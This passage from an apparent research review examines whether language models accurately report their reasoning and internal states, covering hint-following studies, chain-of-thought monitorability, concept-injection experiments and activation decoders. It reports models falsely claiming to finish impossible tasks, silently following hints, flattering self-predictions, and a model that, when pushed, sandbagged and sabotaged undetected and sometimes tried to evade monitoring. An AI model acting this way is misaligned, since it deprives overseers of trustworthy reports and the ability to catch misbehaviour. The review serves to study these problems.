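The researchers also asked the same model, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The attribute it scored highest matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time. The model therefore identified the driver as well without choosing as it did after choosing, much as Nisbett's observers did as well as the people who had read the job applicant's file. This suggests that models name an attribute by judging from the problem what ought to matter, rather than by drawing on any record of how they chose.

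### Whether a model is describing itself

A model in a new conversation might still have information about its own tendencies that other models lack. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this by asking twelve model versions from six companies to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly and the user then objects. The researchers measured how often each model abandoned its correct answer in each exam subject, and compared this with the model's own predictions.

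They scored the predictions by their correlation with the model's behaviour across subjects or situations. The table gives averages over all the evaluations.

| What the predictor had to go on | Whose prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model's, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model's, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model's, about itself | 0.19 |
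| The model's record in other situations | Another model's, about this one | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model's, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model's, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models', about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | An average, with no questions asked | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. With the exact test questions, the difference between asking about itself (0.24) and about AI agents in general (0.28) could be due to chance. A model's answers about itself also predicted other models' behaviour (correlation 0.25) almost as well as its own (correlation 0.27).

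Models' poor predictions of their own behaviour would mean little if all models behaved alike, because they would have no distinctive behaviour to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in which exam subjects are hard for a model is specific to that model. But in tests of whether AI agents follow their given policies, the figure is as high as 97%, and the models still predicted themselves poorly.

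Asking a model about itself consistently made the answers more flattering. Models with only a description of the situation predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher ability scores for themselves. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, predicted that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the exam subject.

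The most advanced models were not reliably better at predicting their own behaviour, though the data could not rule out a small improvement. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed how it behaved, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

A model's statement "I would never do that" is weak evidence of what it will do. We could read it as expressing an intention instead of a prediction, as we would if a student said he was going to fail his exam because he wanted to annoy his parents. But an intention should guide conduct, so we would still need to see whether the model refrains when it has the opportunity to act.

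Models' reports about their current state can also follow what a situation suggests. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models a task they could not complete because the system rejected everything they submitted. At each step they rated their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as relieving "processing strain" but did nothing to help with the task. After using it, they rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. Two of the four models still showed the effect when instructed to ignore such wording.

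Szeider points out that the tool's description could still have changed something inside the models that the ratings reflect, just as a person may feel calmer after taking a sugar pill. But the ratings were not a reliable guide to how the task was going.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning

METR suggests treating a chain of thought mainly as a scratchpad that a model uses to work things out, rather than an account of its thinking. If so, we should expect the chain of thought to leave out hints that the model can use immediately. It is more likely to include hints that take several steps to work out, because the model may need to write those steps down.

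To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and gave them to three models alongside mathematics problems the models could not otherwise solve. The simplest clues stated the answer. In a harder one, the model had to count the letters in a Latin phrase and add 4,002. METR measured how well each model could use each clue without writing any reasoning, so it knew which clues required a chain of thought.

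Even with harder clues, the models did not reliably say they were using one. But they nearly always either said so or wrote out the main steps from the clue to the answer. Among 21,272 runs in which a model needed to write its reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly did neither.

A model can show in its chain of thought how it calculated an answer and still lie about why it did that calculation. METR imagines a model that is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. An investigator can learn from the text how the model reached 23, but to find out why it did that calculation, they have to notice that the problem gave no grounds for it.

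A monitor can often detect when a model has used a clue. METR showed another model the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, and this monitor detected 99.3% of the runs that had used one. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs in which the model had solved the problem itself. If only one run in 100 used a clue, only about 21% of the flags would be correct. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt, because otherwise the models often ignored the clues.

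Other researchers have found the same difference between simple and complex hints. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models often acknowledged hints given as equations but silently adopted plain answers. Dhoot and Hao (2026) compared the two kinds of hint in 11 models, using questions that each model could often answer correctly without a hint. All the models silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the same wrong answer without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For complex hints, no model's increase exceeded 5 points. Some models may have been unable or unwilling to work out the complex hints, so this does not show that they would have acknowledged following them.

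The models that followed hints most often were not the least likely to acknowledge doing so. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google, followed simple hints most often but was average at acknowledging them. GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and was the least likely to acknowledge them. A model that seldom follows hints can therefore have a low overall rate of unacknowledged following, even if it rarely acknowledges the hints it does follow.

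Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not, so a task that one model can't do without showing its working may not require this of a more capable one. Models still wrote out their use of a hint more than 70% of the time in every combination of model and task that Dhoot and Hao tested, including those where they could have worked it out silently. Future training could remove this habit where the models don't need it.

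### How far monitors can rely on the reasoning

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can identify a property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see. A chain of thought can be faithful without being monitorable, for example if it is in French and the monitor cannot read French. It can also leave out a good deal and still reveal that the model is cheating.

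To measure monitorability, researchers need to know what the model did. Guan and colleagues' experiments include versions of the hint experiment, but also problems with only a few known ways to solve them. One asks how fast a subatomic particle must be moving to cover a kilometre in its short lifetime. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of a few results from the theory of relativity, so the researchers check whether the monitor can find one of them in the model's reasoning. In other experiments, the outcome shows what the model did. For example, a model that passes the tests for an impossible programming task must have tampered with them.

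Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that could read them did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. The main exception was a set of tasks that models could not complete because tools were broken or essential information was missing. Some models falsely claimed to have finished, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues suggest that a lie this simple probably requires no written reasoning.

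These comparisons would be less useful if models could easily control what they write in their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tested this in 13 models by giving them instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made them slightly more compliant. Following such instructions is only a rough stand-in for hiding a purpose, and OpenAI warned that the test might overestimate or underestimate models' ability to hide one.

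OpenAI published that study in March 2026. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which could control its reasoning much better. When Astra's chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths, meaning that even monitors that could see both the reasoning and the actions did worse.

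When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes completed sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside text about something else, so it may be able to evade monitors mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the results with complex hints. But the range of such tasks grows as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

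OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on Astra's reasoning, some of that drop could be due to Astra revealing less in its reasoning. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release, OpenAI says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

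### Omission, confabulation or concealment

A model that answers "fish" because of a hint and never mentions the hint may have left it out of an otherwise accurate account. It may have confabulated the reasons it gave. Or it may have concealed the hint, meaning it registered the hint's influence and kept the hint out of the text for that reason. The basic hint experiment cannot distinguish these cases because it records only that the model changed its answer and did not mention the hint.

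*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many apparent failures are omissions, because a network carries out many operations in parallel and any explanation in words must leave most of them out. It also warns that training models to mention hints may teach them only to do that, and not to report what actually decides their answers. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account. But in these experiments the hint usually decided which answer the model gave, so an explanation that omits the hint doesn't explain why the model chose that answer.

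We can separate the possibilities further by asking two questions.

| Explanation | Did the reasons it gave affect the answer? | Does it mention the hint more when it has less reason to hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Yes | No |
| Confabulation | No | No |
| Concealment | Possibly | Yes |

Researchers can answer the first question by changing the stated reasons and checking whether the answer changes. Freedman and Toni did this by removing the attributes that models had named. If removing an attribute changed a model's choice, that attribute had probably influenced it, even if the model had left out a stronger influence. In the fish example, a researcher could replace the claims about fish in the chain of thought with ones that favour obesity and let the model continue. If it still answered "fish", the original claims probably hadn't led it to that answer.

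Answering the second question requires keeping the hint the same while changing what the model might lose by mentioning it. Anthropic's results for different types of hint come close to this. R1 mentioned the troubling hints about half as often as hints in general, as we would expect if it was concealing them, but Claude mentioned them more often. However, the hints also differed in wording and in how noticeable they were, so neither result shows whether the model was concealing them. A better test would give every model the same hint, with instructions that either allowed or forbade its use.

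Telling a model to hide something tests whether it can, but not whether it would do so unprompted. OpenAI's most relevant evidence is that Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes tried to evade monitoring just because it knew about the monitor. To confirm that this is concealment, researchers would need to compare harmful and harmless tasks, each with and without a monitor. A model that writes less whenever it is monitored may only be reacting to an unfamiliar instruction. If a monitored model leaves things out only when it is doing something harmful, concealment is more likely.

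Asking a model afterwards whether a hint influenced its answer is useful but inconclusive. Guan and colleagues found that follow-up questions made models easier to monitor. But the hint is usually still in the conversation, so a model that says it was influenced may have worked this out by rereading the conversation, as an observer could. Denials are also hard to interpret. On one test of harmful behaviour, the models Blandfort and Pawar studied flatly denied that they would misbehave, but gave more varied and informative answers about AI agents in general. The models may have been hiding what they knew about themselves, or training may have taught them to deny such things regardless of what they knew. Blandfort and Pawar say that their experiments cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

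The word "concealment" can also make a result sound more conclusive than it is. Dhoot and Hao use it whenever a model follows a hint without saying so, which includes omission and confabulation. To show that a model concealed a hint in the stricter sense, researchers would have to use tools that read its activations to find where it represents the hint's influence, and then show that this representation keeps the hint out of the text.

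## Whether language models can observe their own states

In an ordinary chat, a Claude model can usually identify its version because the instructions that precede the conversation include its name. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) left those instructions out and asked recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI to identify themselves. They correctly identified their model family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on a capability index. Letting models search the web and test themselves barely changed their answers. Variengien, who ran these experiments quickly, suggests that models' descriptions of themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour.

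A model can describe its own state correctly without the description being grounded in that state. Ackerman (2026) warns in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that models can assemble convincing introspective answers from text they remember. They can also draw on what they have just written. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's explanation of how it produced a piece of "creative" writing is not introspection. Like a critic, a model can give a believable account of how its poem was written by rereading the poem.

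### Comparing a model with an outsider

In a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model that had learned from records of that behaviour, according to the summary in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026). The second model had those records, so the first model's advantage presumably came from something inside it.

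*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises two reservations about Binder and colleagues' result. Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, so the result does not show that models develop this ability without such training. A model may also predict its answer by working the answer out. For example, a model asked whether it would choose tea or coffee can make the choice and report it without examining anything about itself. Similarly, a woman asked whether she will take a job may think about the job rather than her state of mind.

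Other comparisons have found no advantage. Lederman and Mahowald cite a study in which some smaller models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than other models predicted it. Training may explain part of the disagreement, since Binder's models had been trained to predict their own behaviour.

Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if its way of learning about its own states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same or less computation. They asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and found that models could seem to introspect while failing this standard. For example, a model might guess that its temperature is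 high because it has just written something wild, but anyone who read the text could make the same guess.

To find out which internal state a model's report came from, researchers have to change a state and see whether the report changes with it. Showing that the model reports on itself more accurately than outsiders can is not enough, even if the advantage is clear.

### Adding a concept to the activations

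Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether language models can observe their own states by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected the concept. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls the method "targeted digital neurosurgery".

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must also influence the description internally, which rules out a model that infers it is obsessed with bread by rereading three sentences it wrote about bread. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state before reporting it.

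The last condition addresses answers that are accurate and depend on an internal state, even though the model registered nothing about itself before giving them. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, because a push towards the word "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes".

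To build a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread, and researchers can add it to the activations while the model is processing something else:

new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

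If activations had only three numbers, with values of (5, 1, 2) for bread and (2, 1, 3) on average, the vector would be (3, 0, −1). At a strength of 2, the researcher would add 6 to the first number and subtract 2 from the third.

Lindsey first told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and would do so on some trials. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials.

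A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20% of the injections with no false alarms. Every "yes" will be right, but 44% of its "no" answers will be wrong.

In the successful trials, the model said it had noticed something before it wrote anything about the concept, so it could not have learned of the injection from its own text. In one example, Lindsey made a vector from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported an "overly intense" thought related to loudness or shouting. Lindsey points out that "overly intense" may be an embellishment, because the experiment can verify only that the model detected the injection and identified the concept.

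The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the injection. Someone questioning a model about a suspected hidden purpose would usually be unable to tell it what to look for, since they would not know which state to ask about.

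### Asking a model whether it meant its words

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested what a model bases its answer on when asked about its intention. The researcher gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When the researcher asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

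A model could judge whether it intended a word in its earlier output in two ways. It could reread the sentence and calculate what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it made before the word appeared. The second is possible because a model's later processing can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation. The transcript is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from it which method the model used.

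Lindsey therefore left the text alone and changed the earlier activations. After he added the vector for bread before the word "bread" appeared, Opus 4.1 could accept the word as its own, and it then made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one case the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and counted how often a model called the word an accident. Models did so less often when he added the matching concept than when he added nothing or a different concept. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 and weaker in many other models. Adding the concept later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect. The model therefore wasn't claiming the word just because the concept was active when it answered.

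This is good evidence that the answer depended partly on an earlier internal state, but it is less clear that the state was an intention. Lindsey had made the vector from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about bread, so it might represent a plan to say the word or only bread as a topic. If it represented only the topic, the model could have accepted the word because it seemed to fit what had come before. Researchers could test this with a second vector, made from activations recorded in passages that mention bread, at points where the model is about to say something else. If that vector worked equally well, the model would probably be judging whether the word fitted.

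The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" was also false, since the researcher had written the word. Some of the brain-surgery patients made a similar mistake when a strong current to the parietal cortex convinced them that they had moved. So even if an internal state produced a report, the report may be wrong about what caused the act.

The best layer for this experiment was just over halfway through the network, and the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms. A model that does well at one kind of self-report may therefore do badly at another.

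### Noticing that something is there, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the detection experiment on two large models whose weights are public, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at many layers. The ranges in the table run from the worst layer to the best and exclude incoherent answers.

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
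| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognised the concept, we would expect their mistakes to be close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected that something unusual had happened but could not tell what it was.

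Three further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers made the concept word appear in the model's earlier reply, where the model could read it. This increased correct naming more than it increased detection. In the second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words and its right ones after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

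An injection that continues during the answer keeps pushing the model towards the concept, which may be why the model names it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who get a real signal that something has happened and then invent a story about what it was. The same doubt applies to Claude, because Lindsey also continued the injections while the model answered. The order of events in his successful trials shows that the model detected the injection before mentioning the concept, but not how it identified the concept.

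The difference between noticing an unusual internal state and identifying it is important for checking intentions. A model that could report only that something odd was going on might alert an investigator to a hidden purpose, but it could not identify that purpose, and any description it gave might be a guess.

A denial can be misleading too. When Qwen and Llama said they had detected nothing, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. The later layers then suppressed this preference, so the models seem to have carried some sign of the injection that never reached their answers.

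### Simpler explanations

An injection might just make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found that injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers. He also considered whether the vector made the model more likely to talk about the concept, since claiming to detect a thought would give it a chance to do so. When he told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

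Lederman and Mahowald asked stranger questions and found more reason to doubt such reports. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. In one of the settings where it did distinguish the two, it still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where it distinguished the two, it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, so a tendency to agree with odd questions explains only part of the result there, though it might explain all of it at other layers.

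Singh and colleagues tested whether models were detecting changes to their activations specifically, or anything unusual. In some trials they injected a concept, in others they made a matching change to the prompt, and in the rest they changed nothing. They then asked the models which had happened. The three open-weight models they tested could not reliably distinguish an injection from an altered prompt.

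This seems to conflict with another of Lindsey's findings. He injected a word while a model was reading an unrelated sentence, and all the Claude models he tested reported the word and copied the sentence at rates well above chance. But Lindsey asked the model separate questions about its "thought" and the text, whereas Singh and colleagues asked where an unexpected disturbance had come from. They also could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

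Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels based on its own activations. Researchers label each sentence by how strongly it activates some pattern in the model, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label a new sentence. If the pattern is strong for sentences about cruelty, the model could do well by noticing which label goes with cruelty, without any access to its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the sentences' meaning no longer helped, the models' accuracy fell close to chance.

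### Whether behaviour can ever be enough

Singh and colleagues argue that even without these problems, behaviour alone could not establish introspection in a strong sense. A language model uses its activations for everything it does. When it labels a film review as negative, it uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but we would not say that it observes that representation. A task whose answer depends on the model's activations may likewise require no self-observation, because the model may treat the information as ordinary input even if it seems private to an outsider.

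On one view, introspection requires a second-order process, a computation whose input is a representation of another, first-order computation in the same system. The two can fail separately. The model gives a wrong answer if the first-order process fails, but a failure in the second-order process may leave it with a right answer and unjustified doubt. To show that a model has a second-order process, researchers would need to look inside it and find machinery separable from the machinery that does the original task.

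Singh and colleagues discuss a study of Google's Gemma 3 that located a set of components that detect anomalies. Adding a single learned vector made the model report injections far more often, while leaving most of the underlying computation unchanged. How often a model reports an injection therefore depends heavily on how ready it is to report one, which training affects. Singh and colleagues think the anomaly detector could be either a first-order or a second-order process.

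A report may not need to meet this standard to be useful as evidence of an intention. A car's fuel gauge doesn't observe itself, but a driver can rely on it because its reading changes with the amount of fuel. Similarly, we could use a model's reports about its plans if they changed when the plans did and stayed the same otherwise. The failure to distinguish injections from altered prompts is a more serious problem, because a driver couldn't learn much about the fuel from a gauge that also moved whenever the car hit a bump.

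Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published on the blog of the research organisation Eleos AI on 4 December 2026, reviews the first year of this research. Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results he could explain without introspection. He also examined how accurate answers relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states, since this habit could hide an ability to introspect as well as prevent false alarms. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

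Shiller does not regard the question as settled. The models most likely to introspect belong to the leading companies, and outsiders can't inject anything into them. But because simpler explanations can account for similar behaviour in public models, he thinks researchers with special access must now show that their models are different. That seems right for the detection experiments, but it is less clear how far it applies to the forced-word experiment, where the injection had its effect only if it came before the word.

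### Comparing how a model chooses with how it reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for evidence that a model's self-reports are grounded. If the same stored information produces both a choice and the report about it, the same parts of the network should be important for both.

Researchers trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. For example, Gregor Samsa might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers gave each character random weights for the five attributes, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and trained it only on the resulting choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state the weights. They then compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices, much as Morris and colleagues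 did with people choosing between flats.

The largest model tested, a version of Qwen3, learned to choose well before it could describe how it chose. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the characters' preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights matched its choices with a correlation of only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Nobody had trained it to report the weights. Some smaller models learned to choose just as well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of what they did.

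As the reports improved, the information about preferences seemed to move to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in an early enough layer for its existing mechanisms to put it into words. They tested this on a smaller model that could not report its weights accurately. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

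*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, proposes that a model can report, control and reason with only some of its internal representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If so, a model might base its report of one state on the state itself, but only guess about another that also affects its behaviour.

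Atkinson and colleagues then asked if they could tell whether a model's reports were accurate without reading them. They made 32 pairs of models, with one model in each pair built on the version from step 3,000 and the other on the version from step 1,000. They trained both on the same new character with the same data. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the later version described their choices accurately.

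In each model, the researchers gradually turned up the newly trained part of the network from zero to full strength and estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting. They compared the two sets of estimates using a measure that is 1 when the components have the same relative importance in both tasks and 0 when there is no relation.

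The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The most important layer for reporting was the 38th in both groups. For choosing, it was also the 38th in the accurate reporters but the 49th in the others, whose reports may therefore have drawn on the wrong part of the network.

The method doesn't rely on judging whether a report sounds plausible, so a confabulation would not pass just because it is fluent. But all the accurate models came from one version of the original model and all the inaccurate ones from another. The two versions may differ in other ways, and the 32 pairs are not 32 independent tests of whether similarity goes with accuracy. A difference between averages also doesn't show how often the measure would classify a single model correctly.

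The models were also describing the preferences of fictional characters, which is not quite the same as describing themselves. A model may have learned that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, and it can use that knowledge both to choose for him and to answer questions about him. To find out whether a model's reports about its own purposes are grounded, researchers would have to make the same comparison on a task where the model was pursuing a goal of its own, and they would first need to know what that goal was.

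## Looking for intentions inside language models

A model's account of its own goals may be wrong, so researchers also try to read those goals from its activations. Their findings can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that researchers can decode some information from the activations, such as where the model is heading. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so changing it changes what the model does. The strongest is that the information plays the role of an intention, with the signs of commitment Bratman described.

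Suppose the detective who follows the shopper round town finds a list in his coat. She can read "butter" on it even if he has forgotten about it. If she secretly changes the word to "margarine" and he buys margarine, he is using the list. She could test whether he is committed to buying what is on it by seeing if he tries a second shop when the first has sold out.

### Reading a route from activations

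In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a model finds its way to a goal on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model saw the whole grid as text and wrote some reasoning before choosing each move.

The researchers trained a probe to predict what each square contained from the model's activations. Using activations from just before the model started reasoning, the probe classified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it often missed walls.

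The model may have made some of its mistakes because it was heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. But a move can go in only four directions, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid more often (about 87% of the time) than the decoded map (82.5%), so the probe had not recovered exactly the information the model used to choose its moves.

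Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. With activations from after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is easy to beat because routes to a goal often run straight and a decoder can learn that. The decoder might also have calculated a route from the two positions instead of reading a plan. Larger decoders did not do consistently better, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

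To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the model's next move. The move changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Researchers can decode the map and the plan, but these preliminary tests do not show that the model relies on them in that form.

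The model's behaviour also gave some evidence about its commitment. An agent committed to a goal should ignore things that don't help it get there. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model still nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

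*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) found better evidence of use with a simpler task. The researchers gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked what the capital is. While a model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate prompt that made it describe them, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each city. On a scale from −1 (only New York) to 1 (only Paris), Google's Gemma 3 typically scored 0.45 without the false claim, −0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post, and −0.40 when it came from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

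The researchers then amplified one of the two answers in the activations. The models gave the intended answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, so they were using what the researchers had decoded. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call any representation that guides the answer a belief, whether or not the model treats it as true. Friedman and Duede would point out that this measure might not distinguish a model that had come to believe the claim from one that was humouring the user.

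### Translating activations into words

A probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for, so it can miss a purpose that nobody suspects. In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that describes an activation in ordinary English without researchers having to ask a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

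A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training changes both models to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

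reconstruction loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. To get the squared distance, we subtract each number in ĥ from the matching number in h, square the differences and add them up. If the paragraphs leave out something that takes up a large part of the activation, the distance will be large.

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

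variance explained = 1 − reconstruction loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average activation is typically at a squared distance of 0.5 from the original and the rebuilt one is at 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

The researchers first trained both models on written summaries of the text that had produced each activation, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction loss then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even a score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, which could include an intention. The score also counts all differences between the numbers equally, so the text could score well while omitting a small part of the activation that determines what the model does.

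The loss doesn't reward explanations for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. When the researchers skipped the summaries in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score went up. The researchers checked the finished tools for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling the points and translating the text into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

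Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries with instructions to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text, so the verbaliser may have learned to write as if activations contained thoughts. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can add plausible inferences. If an activation represents only that the text is about a moral dilemma, the verbaliser might add that the model suspects a test, because models often do in such situations.

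### A rhyme, a sum and a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in several cases where they could compare the tool's explanations with other evidence. In one, they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The tool's explanation of the model's activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

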